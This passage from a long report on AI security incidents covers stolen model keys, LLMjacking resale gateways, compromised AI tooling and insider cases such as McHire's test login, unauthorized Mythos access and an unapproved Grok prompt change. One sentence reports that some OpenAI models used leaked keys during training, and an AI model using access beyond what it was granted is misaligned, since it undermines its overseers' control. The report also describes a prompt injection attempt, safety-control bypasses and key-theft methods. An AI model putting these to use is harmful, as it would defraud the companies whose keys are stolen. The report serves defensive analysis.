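A password on the database, or a firewall in front of it, would have prevented all of this. Removing keys and chat text from the logs would have left an intruder with little worth taking. Closing the database didn't disable the keys in the logs, and Wiz doesn't report whether DeepSeek replaced them.

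### The hiring chatbot with the password 123456

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website on which a chatbot called Olivia collects applicants' details and sets them a personality test. A company called Paradox.ai runs it. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry took a look at McHire after reading complaints that Olivia gave nonsensical answers. They describe what they found in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

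They applied for a job and tried prompt injection on Olivia. It failed, apparently because the chatbot could give only a fixed set of replies. They then turned to the login page for restaurant owners, where a small link led to a separate login for Paradox staff. They got in by entering 123456 as both the username and the password.

This made them administrators of a test restaurant whose only employees were Paradox staff, so they hadn't yet reached anyone's private data. To see how the system worked, they applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and opened their application from the employer's side. The page fetched the application from an API using an ID number of about 64 million. When they requested a slightly lower number, the API returned the details of a real McDonald's applicant.

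Programmers call this fault an insecure direct object reference. The server checked that the requester had logged in but not whether the account was allowed to access the requested record. The retailer's assistant needs the same authorization check before it shows an employee a particular customer's order.

Each response could include an applicant's name, email address, phone number and answers. It also included a token that the researchers could have used to log in to the website as that applicant.

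Carroll and Curry conclude that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants, a figure that seems to come from the record numbers. Paradox objects in *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the records were chats with no personal data and no candidate attached. If that's right, 64 million is an upper limit on the number of people affected, and the true number could be less than half of that. The proven disclosure is five records containing personal data, out of seven that Carroll and Curry downloaded to confirm the fault.

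Carroll and Curry reported the problem at 5:46 pm on 30 June, and by 7:31 pm the password no longer worked. Paradox confirmed late the next evening that it had also fixed the API, though it says it made that fix within a few hours of the report. It also set up an address for reporting security problems, which Carroll and Curry had looked for but not found, and announced a bug bounty programme.

The account lacked a decent password and a second proof of identity. A rule that closes unused accounts would have been an even better safeguard. *Responsible Security Update* states that nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019. Paradox had since raised its password standards but had not applied them to this account. If the system had checked permission to view each record, there would have been almost no damage, because the researchers would have seen only a test restaurant with invented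 vacancies.

### What Paradox could and couldn't rule out

Paradox says it is confident, based on its records, that nobody else had used the test account. That may well be true, but according to ian.sh, the API would have given the same data to anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox. A restaurant manager could therefore have done what Carroll and Curry did without using the test account. To rule that out, Paradox would have to search its records for accounts that requested data on other restaurants' applicants. It states that only five candidates had their information viewed, but doesn't say whether it made such a search.

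Krebs on Security (2025) examined collections of stolen passwords and found hundreds from a Paradox developer in Vietnam whose computer malware had infected at the end of June. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. The stolen data also contained a login for the service Paradox's staff use to reach their other systems, along with a session cookie marked as valid until December. Malware had also taken passwords from another employee's computer in late 2024.

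Paradox told Krebs on Security that few of the passwords still worked and that it had required multi-factor authentication since 2020. A stolen session cookie can sometimes let a thief bypass multi-factor authentication, though the server may reject the cookie before its expiry date. Krebs didn't find that anyone had used these credentials to take applicants' data. But Paradox's account had dealt only with the fault Carroll and Curry reported, so its customers would have had to learn about the malware elsewhere.

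Paradox had also announced in 2019 that it had passed two demanding security audits. It explained the audit results by saying that it didn't hold contractors to its internal standards that year. Its later penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, missed the test account and the faulty API. METR also had a security certification when its key was stolen. An audit covers the systems an organisation knows about and chooses to include, so it can easily miss a forgotten account or a researcher's personal server.

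### How far to trust an organisation's own account

METR's account of the March theft is the most useful of the four because it includes details that only METR could have provided. Its staff were used to strange errors, and nobody there was waiting for a bill. A scanner could have found the open dashboard, and a decoy could have recorded an attacker's request for a key, but neither would have revealed those details. An organisation can put events in order from its own logs and ask its staff why they didn't act sooner.

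A company's explanation of what caused a breach can be wrong. In 2023 Chinese state-backed hackers broke into Microsoft-hosted email accounts belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took some 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, Fortune (2024) reports. That September, Microsoft published what it believed was the likely cause. Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) quotes the findings of the Board, a US government panel that later investigated. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that its explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct the public version until March 2024, when the Board was finishing its review. The Board found that Microsoft still didn't know the cause.

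Microsoft has far more security staff than METR or Paradox, so readers should treat any company's first explanation as provisional. Calif's separate assessment makes METR's account of the March theft more reliable, although METR hired Calif. METR also showed its post to several of the AI companies it works with and made what it calls minor wording changes, but readers can't tell what changed.

Most victims of a break-in publish much less than METR did. Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 people who deal with computer break-ins, including investigators, insurers and lawyers, for *Lessons Lost* (2023). A lawyer often directs the technical investigation, because courts may then keep its findings confidential. Most interviewees who discussed this said lawyers discourage investigators from writing formal reports or putting recommended repairs in writing. When there is a report, some lawyers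 suggest changes that obscure the cause. This makes sense for the client, since a customer who sues can use a written admission about an unpatched server as evidence, but it also means that other organisations rarely learn from the mistake.

The interviews focused on companies with cyber insurance and on American law, so the habit may be weaker elsewhere. But it makes detailed accounts like METR's unusual, and the organisations that publish them may differ in other ways too, such as keeping better logs.

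Published incidents can't show how common such failures are. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that an incident enters a public database only if someone detects the harm, recognises that AI was involved, records it and reports it, and the database's editors then pick it up. METR's stolen key went undetected for three weeks. The DeepSeek exposure might never have become public if Wiz hadn't written about it.

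Incidents at well-known companies are also more likely to be reported. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, incident databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. McDonald's and DeepSeek were certain to make headlines, whereas a regional employer with the same hiring software and password as McDonald's probably wouldn't have.

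A further disadvantage of security faults, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), is that a company may quietly fix them or never detect the attacker. Well-meaning outsiders found and reported three of the four faults described here: the bug in METR's viewer, DeepSeek's database and the hiring chatbot's login. Wiz also gained publicity for its business by doing so. A thief who finds such a fault has good reason to keep quiet. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent faults that friendly researchers found in time and underrepresent thefts that victims never noticed.

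## Incident reports: stolen keys and the resale of model access

In cases other than METR's, investigators have traced stolen model access to people who sell it and have described a business with suppliers, resellers and monthly subscriptions.

### From one break-in to a trade

The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024, when it described intruders who had stolen cloud credentials and used them to run language models at the victim's expense. Sysdig used the model's price and the account's usage limits to estimate that such an attack could cost over $46,000 a day. The figure was a potential loss, not an actual bill. Sysdig's researchers also predicted that thieves would turn the practice into a business.

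In December 2024, Microsoft filed a case in a US federal court against people it accused of using stolen credentials to resell access to AI models. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139, collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to enter its service for running OpenAI's models, and bypassed the safety controls. It says they then sold access, along with instructions for making banned content such as fake sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who adapted and sold them, and users, who made the images. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on.

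Storm-2139's customers wanted a model without its safety controls, which Microsoft wouldn't sell them. More recent reports describe resellers who mainly offer ordinary models at a discount, which appeals to far more people.

The most detailed account of this newer trade is *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November by Google's threat researchers and its incident-response business, Mandiant. Mandiant had worked on several cases that year at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the thieves were active in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, the use of hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency. A hijacked computer earns a miner a little each day, while a stolen model account can run up a large bill within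 hours.

### How thieves get in and test what they have

Most of the thieves in Google's cases started with a cloud credential rather than a model key. A model key only lets its holder run models, whereas a cloud credential may let its holder change the customer's account. In several incidents, the victim had never switched on the AI service that appeared on its bill. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) explains that the attackers used stolen access keys to activate Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Gemini API, then ran up charges in minutes or hours. A company that has deployed no AI can therefore be a victim, and it is unlikely to have set a spending limit on a service it doesn't use.

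A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 found a badly configured key for a service account, a machine identity in Google's cloud, and used it to give itself access to a model API. UNC6993 also ran a fake web page that invited people to join a group of AI users. The page asked visitors to paste in a token that the real AI service issues after login, so UNC6993 needed neither the password nor the second proof of identity. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google as saying that UNC6993 then tried to create more keys and activate more services, and quickly accumulated over $100,000 in charges.

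Another group collected companies' model keys from public code on GitHub and tested each one by requesting a single token, the smallest amount of text a model can produce. Such a request costs almost nothing, so it doesn't trigger alerts based on spending or volume, and the victim's detection tools missed it. The thieves who took hrbrmstr's planted keys also kept costs low by trying only the cheapest model. Administrators can look for these tiny requests, but some legitimate programs make them too, for instance to get a yes-or-no answer.

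Thieves can also collect credentials from many companies at once by tampering with software that those companies install. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes such an attack on the makers of the LiteLLM gateway. In May 2026, LiteLLM's makers accidentally published a settings file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. They noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. Many of the website owners in Demir and colleagues' study did the same. In October, an attacker used the key to reach the tool, took a token that controlled LiteLLM's code on GitHub, and released a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials from any machine that installed it.

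The release was available for about two hours, and Wiz counted some 49,000 downloads. The number of victims was probably well below that, because automated systems often download the same package many times. Within four and a half hours of uploading the release, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon credentials from many companies to see which AI models each account could use. No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by 26 October.

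People aren't the only users of leaked keys: OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some of its own models had used them during training.

### How resellers pool stolen access

Google calls the resellers "LLM Mixers". They run the same kind of gateway as the retailer but fill it with stolen keys. A customer pays the reseller and receives a key to the gateway. When the customer sends a request, the gateway checks the customer's balance, attaches a stolen key and forwards the request to the real provider. It then records how much text the customer has used. If a victim revokes one key, the gateway can switch to another, so the customer may not notice.

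The arrangement also hides the customer from the provider, which sees the victim's valid key and the gateway's internet address but nothing that identifies the person who wrote the prompt. In one investigation, Google found two groups cooperating on a single victim. Muncaster reports a wider division of labour between those who break in and those who sell what the intruders find.

Some attackers work hard to keep using a victim's account. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, describes one who used a method that Google calls "burn and rotate". The attacker repeatedly created service accounts and soon deleted them, because a new account could get around the rate limits on an old one. An administrator who found one of these accounts in the logs and tried to disable it might discover that the attacker had already deleted it. The attacker also watched the victim's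 billing page to see how much the attack was costing.

The best-known reseller in the report is Jet Night, which advertised unlimited use for about $60 a month. A legitimate equivalent typically costs $100 to $250, according to *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026). Jet Night also posted outage notices on Telegram, as a software company would. Google believes Jet Night needs stolen keys to make a profit, which is plausible because a reseller paying the providers' normal prices would lose money on every heavy user. But a low price alone doesn't prove theft. David has seen "unlimited premium AI" offered on Reddit for about $20 a month and treats it only as a warning sign.

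Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a very similar business run through gateways it calls "transfer stations". These sell access to commercial models far below the retail price, often through Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. One advertisement offered Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32.9 yuan, roughly $5. Many buyers are ordinary developers who want cheaper access or live where the provider doesn't offer its service.

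Google found an attacker using new-api, a free gateway program, and Unit 42 traced very large numbers of malicious requests to websites running the same program. Honest companies can use new-api too, so its presence on a server isn't evidence of a crime without a connection to a particular victim. Unit 42 followed a victim's fraudulent usage to a transfer station, which makes its link much firmer than the one Pillar Security inferred from its decoys.

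Google's term covers only gateways that sell unauthorised access, whereas transfer stations are a grey market. Unit 42 says many operators turn to stolen credentials, but it doesn't estimate their share. A station could also pool free accounts, as some programs in Hou and colleagues' study do, which would break the provider's terms but leave no customer with a bill. The size of the grey market therefore doesn't measure how much access thieves have stolen.

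Unit 42 also explains why a developer's account can be worth more to a reseller than a key. Whoever controls a privileged account can create new keys, add models, switch off the alerts and logs, and remove the billing limit that would stop a thief who holds only a key.

### How large are the losses?

In individual cases, Google saw fraudulent charges exceed $100,000 in a single day, and reach up to $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. Muncaster quotes both figures from the report, and Sugue confirms that a reseller passed almost $1 million in costs to one company. The thief in the METR case used an average of about $28,600 in credits a day. At $100,000 a day, a victim would reach $1 million in ten days, before the end of a monthly billing cycle.

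Google also reports more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, or about 17 a second. Duggan attributes both these requests and the loss of nearly $1 million to Jet Night, but the requests probably did not cause the whole loss, and Sugue presents the two as separate facts. If the requests had caused it all, each would have cost about $2, and Google could have reported a daily figure of nearly $1 million rather than one "exceeding $100,000".

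Unit 42's figures also support the conclusion that the eight hours were probably a small part of a longer theft. It says transfer stations can generate tens of millions of requests a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, which is around one cent per request. At that price, 500,000 requests would cost only about $5,000. This is a rough check, because prices vary enormously with the model and the length of the text.

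Unit 42 also reports a loss of nearly $1 million. Attackers found credentials that someone had exposed by accident and added them to a transfer station within minutes. Neither Unit 42 nor Google names the victim, so both cases may involve the same company, and adding the two losses together could count the same money twice.

These figures don't describe a typical victim. Duggan, who read Google's full report, points out that it gives no number of incidents or victims and no total loss, so the published sums are the large cases that Google chose to show. A company that loses $300 and changes its key is unlikely to hire Mandiant or Unit 42, and so is unlikely to appear in their reports. Google and Palo Alto Networks also sell protection against this kind of theft.

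Unit 42 says that victims have very little recourse to recover the money they lose, because the provider received valid requests and supplied the service. It warns that the cost could bankrupt a small business.

The thieves probably earn much less than their victims lose. At $60 a month, a reseller would need almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million. Because it doesn't pay for the models, a reseller with fewer customers could still profit, and it has little reason to discourage wasteful use. Its main expenses are stolen credentials and servers, and it has to replace keys that victims revoke.

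The price of credentials may be rising. Techzine, a technology news site, cites a Google finding that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026. The average alone doesn't show why. Demand may have grown, victims may have started closing stolen accounts sooner, making working ones scarcer, or the accounts on sale may have come with larger allowances.

### Why a gateway multiplies the damage

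Compromising a gateway multiplies the damage because the gateway holds the keys for every provider. Microsoft found this when it investigated a compromised LiteLLM gateway, a case it published in August 2026.

Microsoft thinks the attackers very likely exploited flaws in a gateway reachable from the internet. One flaw let a logged-in user run commands on the machine, and another could remove the need to log in. The attackers first copied secrets from the running gateway, including the providers' keys, the gateway's master key and the login for its database. They then installed more programs, removed other criminals' cryptocurrency miners from the machine and prepared to run their own. Next, they used the stolen login to open the database and copy its records of models and virtual keys. They also left several ways to get back in.

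After such a break-in, the company has to replace its keys at every provider, the database password and all the virtual keys. Each application that uses a virtual key will stop working until someone gives it a new one, so the company will be strongly tempted to delay the replacement.

LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys it stores, but this may not have helped, because these attackers had already read the gateway's settings, where operators usually keep the decryption key.

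The mining may have helped defenders notice the attack, because it puts a heavy load on the processor and can slow the machine. Copying keys causes no such load, so an administrator who deleted the miner and restarted the gateway could believe the incident was over while the attackers still held every key. Microsoft lists the exposure of these keys among the effects of the attack but describes no fraudulent use of them, so any resulting bill is unknown.

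In a second case, the attackers wanted only keys and installed no miner. They broke into RAGFlow, a program that lets a model answer questions from a company's documents, and altered it to copy each provider key as a user entered it. If the company had responded to a suspicious bill by entering a new key in RAGFlow, the attackers would have received that key too. Replacing keys therefore helps only after the owner has cleaned or rebuilt the system that holds them.

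Outside suppliers can hold a similar collection of keys. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* describes an intrusion at Braintrust, whose platform helps companies test and monitor their AI applications. Hackers got into one of its Amazon cloud accounts and compromised provider keys that it stored for customers. A report of suspicious behaviour alerted Braintrust on 4 May 2026, and it asked customers the next day to replace their keys. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an intrusion in October affecting the web console of the coding tool OpenCode may have exposed users' keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini. In both cases, even customers who had protected their own systems perfectly would have had to replace their keys.

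### An inactive account and 29 provider keys

*Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) uses Comet's disclosure to describe an intrusion at Comet, another testing company. The intruder didn't need an administrator's account. Comet makes Opik, an open-source platform on which one model can grade another's answers. The grading model runs at an outside provider, so Opik stores the provider's key.

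Between 24 and 26 October 2026, the intruder used an ordinary user's API key from an account that nobody was using. The account had no administrator rights and no access to customers' workspaces, but it could enter a few of Comet's internal test workspaces. The intruder then used a flaw in the settings for model providers to obtain 29 of Comet's own keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. Comet says it has no evidence that the user's key had leaked from its systems.

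Comet hasn't explained exactly how the intruder extracted the keys, but its fix suggests a likely method. Once a user saves a provider's key, Opik hides it on the screen but continues to use it in the background. A user who can edit the settings might leave the hidden key in place and change only the address for Opik's requests, pointing it to a server they control. Opik would then send the key to that server. After the incident, Comet required users to re-enter the key whenever they change the address, and restricted the addresses that Opik can contact. The attackers who targeted LiteLLM's connection check on Zenity's decoys exploited a similar weakness.

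This is another form of the confused deputy problem. The intruder had no permission to read the key, but Opik did, and the intruder could choose where Opik sent it. Authentication worked as designed, because the user's key was genuine. The failure was in authorisation, which let an account with no apparent privileges obtain credentials worth far more than its own.

"No administrator rights" is therefore a poor description of what the account could do. Exploiting the flaw required permission to edit provider settings, and Comet doesn't say whether the inactive account had it. The intruder also created new accounts and may have used one of them instead. Either way, if Comet had removed the inactive account from its test workspaces, that key would have given no access to them. Paradox had the same problem with its forgotten test account.

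An AI provider noticed unusual activity and alerted Comet, which hadn't detected the theft itself. Comet revoked the keys, removed the account from every workspace and checked its workspaces for other members who no longer needed access. It also began monitoring changes to provider settings. Based on its logs for every account the attacker created, Comet says the attacker reached no customer data and none of the customers' own provider keys. Nobody outside Comet has publicly confirmed this.

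The same flaw could be easier to exploit on a self-hosted copy of Opik. Comet says the October incident didn't affect these copies, but earlier versions contained the flaw. A standard installation also has no login, so anyone who can reach it can edit its provider settings. The update makes users re-enter the key, but on the usual installations it leaves the new address restriction in a relaxed mode that doesn't prevent server-side request forgery.

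### Harms beyond the bill

A provider that detects abuse will trace it first to the account that paid for the request. According to Microsoft, Storm-2139's customers made banned images with credentials belonging to Microsoft's paying customers. In the decoy records from Zenity and Amazon, attackers used other people's models to direct break-ins. A company whose access is misused this way has to persuade the provider, and possibly the police, that a stranger wrote the prompts. If all its own requests pass through a gateway that keeps records, it can show that the abusive requests came from elsewhere. It may have no such evidence if its developers call the provider directly from their own machines.

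The provider may suspend the account while it investigates. If the retailer's assistant used that account, the customer-service staff would lose access to the assistant. Even without a suspension, a thief can disrupt the service by using up the requests that the provider allows per minute. Staff would then see errors like those caused by heavy demand on a busy day. Published reports rarely mention these interruptions, so there is no good estimate of how common or costly they are.

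Whether a thief can also read private data depends on the type of credential stolen. A plain model key usually allows new requests but doesn't reveal old conversations, although some of the Google keys that Leon found also gave access to uploaded files. A cloud credential can give access to much more. The attackers in Google's cases searched code, logs and databases for further credentials, and any of these may hold customers' information.

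Attackers can also steal prompts from the companies that run the models. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports such thefts at three hosting companies that served customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers. OpenRouter dropped the three companies and removed 125 endpoints from the list it offers to customers who want "zero data retention", a promise that the host won't keep their prompts. That promise can't protect a prompt from an intruder who copies it as it arrives.

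The reseller's customers take a similar risk. Every prompt passes through the reseller's gateway, where the operator can read it. Unit 42 warns that an operator could search these prompts for sensitive data and make the customer the next victim. A developer who pastes a company's code into a cheap coding assistant may be giving it to credential thieves. The operator can also send requests to an inferior model and keep the difference in price. A customer may find this substitution hard to detect from a single answer.

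Resale also lets a reseller's customers get around the provider's identity checks, including any country restrictions, because they use the identity of a company that has already passed. Unit 42 says states could use transfer stations to collect answers from leading models and train their own on them at much lower cost, but it doesn't document a case. Techzine reports that some campaigns to extract knowledge from Google's models exceeded 100 million prompts, but doesn't connect them to stolen keys.

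The provider can see the prompts sent with a stolen key, even if it attributes them to the wrong customer. Attackers can avoid this by running open-weight models, which anyone can download, in cloud accounts they have broken into. Google suspects that UNC6508, a group with alleged links to China, has done so, according to SiliconANGLE. No commercial model provider handles the prompts in that case, so none can notice the abuse or cut off access. Only the owner of the cloud account or the cloud company can stop it.

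## Incident reports: employees, contractors and vendors

Most people who steal access to a model first have to steal a credential or find a page without a login. Insiders, who include employees, contractors and vendors' staff, already have working accounts issued by the organisation. A vendor's staff may have as much access as employees do, although the vendor hires them, trains them and decides when they leave.

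### Four kinds of insider

A malicious insider uses legitimate rights to take or damage something. A careless one leaves a key or a system where outsiders can reach it, as METR's researcher did with the dashboard. Other insiders do nothing wrong, but an outsider steals their password or session and acts in their name. The malware on the Paradox developer's computer collected what an outsider would need to do this. Finally, a contractor or vendor may have more rights than the job requires. Even if they never misuse those rights, someone else may be able to by deceiving, bribing or befriending them.

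Strong authentication helps mainly against stolen accounts, because malicious employees, careless employees and contractors with too many permissions all log in with their own accounts.

The four can look much alike in the server's logs, because each appears as a valid account making requests that the system allows. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know what the person's job required that day, which access logs rarely record.

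### How ordinary access turns into a breach

Suppose an engineer at the retailer needs to read saved conversations to investigate a fault. A standing right to read them, which lasts until somebody removes it, would let the engineer, or anyone who steals the engineer's account, copy conversations for years afterwards. If the right expires after one afternoon, someone who steals the account the next day cannot use it to read the conversations.

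Shared accounts cause different problems. If five agency workers use one login for the admin console, the logs show only the account, so the retailer can't tell which of the five exported the customer list. When one of them leaves, an administrator has to change the password for the other four, which is inconvenient and easy to put off. Sharing also weakens multi-factor authentication, because whoever holds the phone has to read the code out to the others.

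Companies are especially likely to be late in removing vendors' access. A contractor's project may end in March without anyone telling the administrator, because the contractor was never on the retailer's payroll. The key still works in June, when the contractor may have forgotten about it. Comet's intruder used a key from an inactive account of this kind.

An engineer who can edit an AI assistant's instructions without approval could make it reveal customers' addresses, either deliberately or through a badly worded sentence. If a colleague has to approve the edit, a malicious engineer must get that colleague's help or hide what the edit does, and the colleague has a chance to catch accidental errors.

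### The guessed location of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it withheld from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws, so restricting access was the main safety measure. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

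Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had used the model regularly since the day of the announcement. The report relied on documents and one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

One member of the group that accessed Claude Mythos worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The members also knew how Anthropic had labelled the locations of earlier models, and they used that pattern to correctly guess the new model's location. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*,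 traces some of their knowledge of the labels to data hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

The group and Anthropic gave accounts that overlap only in part.

| Question | What Bloomberg heard from its source and the group | What Anthropic said, as others reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use Mythos? | Yes, with a live demonstration | First that it was investigating, later that it had revoked the access |
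| Since when? | 7 April | No date |
| By what route? | A contractor's access and a guess | Possibly one vendor's environment |
| How far did it go? | Other unreleased models too | No evidence of anything beyond that environment |
| What did they do with it? | Harmless tasks, no hacking | No description |

The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access when it met the reporter. The starting date is less certain, because it depends on the anonymous source and on unpublished documents.

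Anthropic's first statement confirmed only that it was looking into a report. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's bulletin of 28 April, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), is the source for its later statement about revoking access. Revoking access implies that someone had it, so this amounts to second-hand confirmation. According to the bulletin, Anthropic reported no other concerns about access control. The bulletin isn't reliable on every detail, since it dates the model's release to 14 April, a week later than The Next Web does. If the group's starting date is right, the access lasted between two and three weeks.

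The claim about other unreleased models and the exact use of the contractor's credentials remain unproved. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) reports a claim that the group exploited shared vendor accounts and API keys, and a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) also mentions shared credentials. Neither account comes from Anthropic or the vendor. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum got in, China already had too. He offered no evidence for this, but the estimate that thousands of people at the approved companies could use the model is plausible and makes further leaks likely.

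It is also unclear whether the contractor was supposed to have access to Mythos. The need to guess its location suggests not, because an approved tester would have been told where it was. In that case, the contractor's account had more rights than the job required, and the server failed to limit it to the models the contractor was meant to evaluate. If the contractor was an approved tester, the failure was letting friends use the account.

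A stronger login probably wouldn't have prevented the access in either case. Tying the account to one approved device would have made it harder for friends elsewhere to log in, but the contractor could still have logged in and typed the friends' requests.

### Why Anthropic heard about it from a reporter

Hart (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, argues that Anthropic should have noticed first. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that the company can log and track the use of its models, and there were only about fifty approved organisations to check against. Hart also points out that the Mercor breach was public before the launch, so Anthropic knew that outsiders might have details of its systems.

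A daily check of the logs for accounts that were not approved to use Mythos would have exposed the group if the contractor's firm had no right to the model. If the firm did have that right, the logs would have shown what looked like an approved tester sending ordinary requests, perhaps at odd hours or from new places.

The group's behaviour also made detection harder. Tech Brew (2026) quotes Bloomberg's description of members "building simple websites", and SiliconANGLE says they avoided offensive tasks, reportedly to escape notice. Monitoring only for attempts to write attack software would have missed them, and would also miss a spy studying how the model behaves before using it for anything dangerous.

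### Why a hidden address isn't an access control

A program uses a server's address to send it requests, but the address doesn't identify the sender. If a server's only protection is that outsiders don't know its address, anyone who learns the address has the same access as the intended users.

People can't keep a service's address secret for long, because they have to use it. It ends up in browser histories, server logs, manuals and messages between colleagues, and anyone who has worked with the service may remember it. An administrator can cancel one person's key, but to shut out one person who knows the address, the administrator has to move the whole service and give every legitimate user the new address.

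Names that follow a pattern are also easy to guess. Suppose a provider labels its models by family, version and release date, and newspapers have printed the family name. Three plausible versions and sixty plausible dates give 180 combinations, which a program can try in a minute or two. A random 128-bit address would have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so nobody could guess it. But such an address is a bearer token in a URL, which Jones and Hardt advise against, and a contractor could still pass it to a friend.

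It is also unclear exactly what the group guessed. Most reports describe a web address, but an outside executive cited in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* says access reportedly came from changing a model name. The two methods are closely related. Many providers serve all their models at one address and each request specifies a model, so a person with a valid key can enter a different model name.

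Both guesses fail if the server, after authenticating the account, checks which models that account may use and refuses all others. LiteLLM's virtual keys carry a list of permitted models, while McHire's API lacked the equivalent check for job applications. Operators can also return the same error message for a forbidden model as for one that doesn't exist, so that outsiders can't discover the names of unreleased models by guessing.

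The Next Web argues that the group exploited the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and a vendor's controls. That fits what Anthropic has said, but it doesn't make the vendor solely responsible. If the vendor's environment passed requests on to Anthropic's servers, as evaluation tools usually do, Anthropic could still have controlled there which models the vendor's account could use.

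### An unapproved change to Grok's instructions

Insiders can also do harm without taking anything. On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about unrelated subjects, including baseball.

The next day, xAI said in a statement on X that someone had modified Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, instructing it to give a specific answer on a political topic. According to xAI, the change violated company policy and bypassed the review required for such changes.

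The prompt in question is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before each user's message. Changing it requires no retraining or access to the weights. Anyone with permission to edit this one text file can alter the model's answers to millions of people within minutes, so the file is far more sensitive than it looks.

xAI didn't say who made the change, or how. It promised that employees would no longer be able to modify the prompt without review, which suggests that an employee did it, though the statement would also fit an outsider using an employee's stolen account. Unless it was a stolen account, a stronger login would have made no difference. The weakness was that one person could put a change into service alone, despite a rule against it. A review that people can skip depends on everyone's willingness to follow it.

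xAI had already had a warning in February 2025, when users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said that an employee had thought the instruction would help and added it without asking anyone. By his account, the February insider was careless. The motive for the May change is unknown, but the same gap allowed both changes.

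After the May incident, xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and announced a team to monitor its answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders spot strange instructions, but they can't confirm that the published text is the one in use. They also can't confirm that the May change was unauthorised, because the only evidence is xAI's own statement.

### A government employee's xAI key

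Two months later, on 14 July 2025, Krebs on Security reported that Marko Elez, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency, had posted a script containing a different working xAI key on GitHub the day before. The key gave access to at least 52 models, probably many more than an ordinary customer could use. The report doesn't explain why Elez had such a key.

GitGuardian's scanner detected the key, and the security consultant Philippe Caturegli emailed Elez about it. The script soon disappeared from GitHub, but the key still worked.

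The leak drew a lot of attention because Elez's government work had given him access to sensitive databases at several agencies, including the Social Security Administration. But the key was for a private company's service, and nothing in the report shows that it gave access to any government data or that a stranger used it. A careless insider had a broad, long-lasting key that worked without a login, so even the strongest login would have made no difference.

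In an earlier leak at xAI, an employee published a key that gave access to about 60 models, some of them apparently built for Musk's other companies, SpaceX and Tesla. According to Krebs on Security, GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked almost two months later, on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. If only the person who made the mistake is warned, they may not understand the warning, may overlook it or may not want to tell a manager.

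### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer designs

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is a malicious insider case, and its evidence has been tested more thoroughly than that of the other cases. Ding stole documents rather than a model or a key. The documents describe the machines that train and run Google's models, including its custom chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer.

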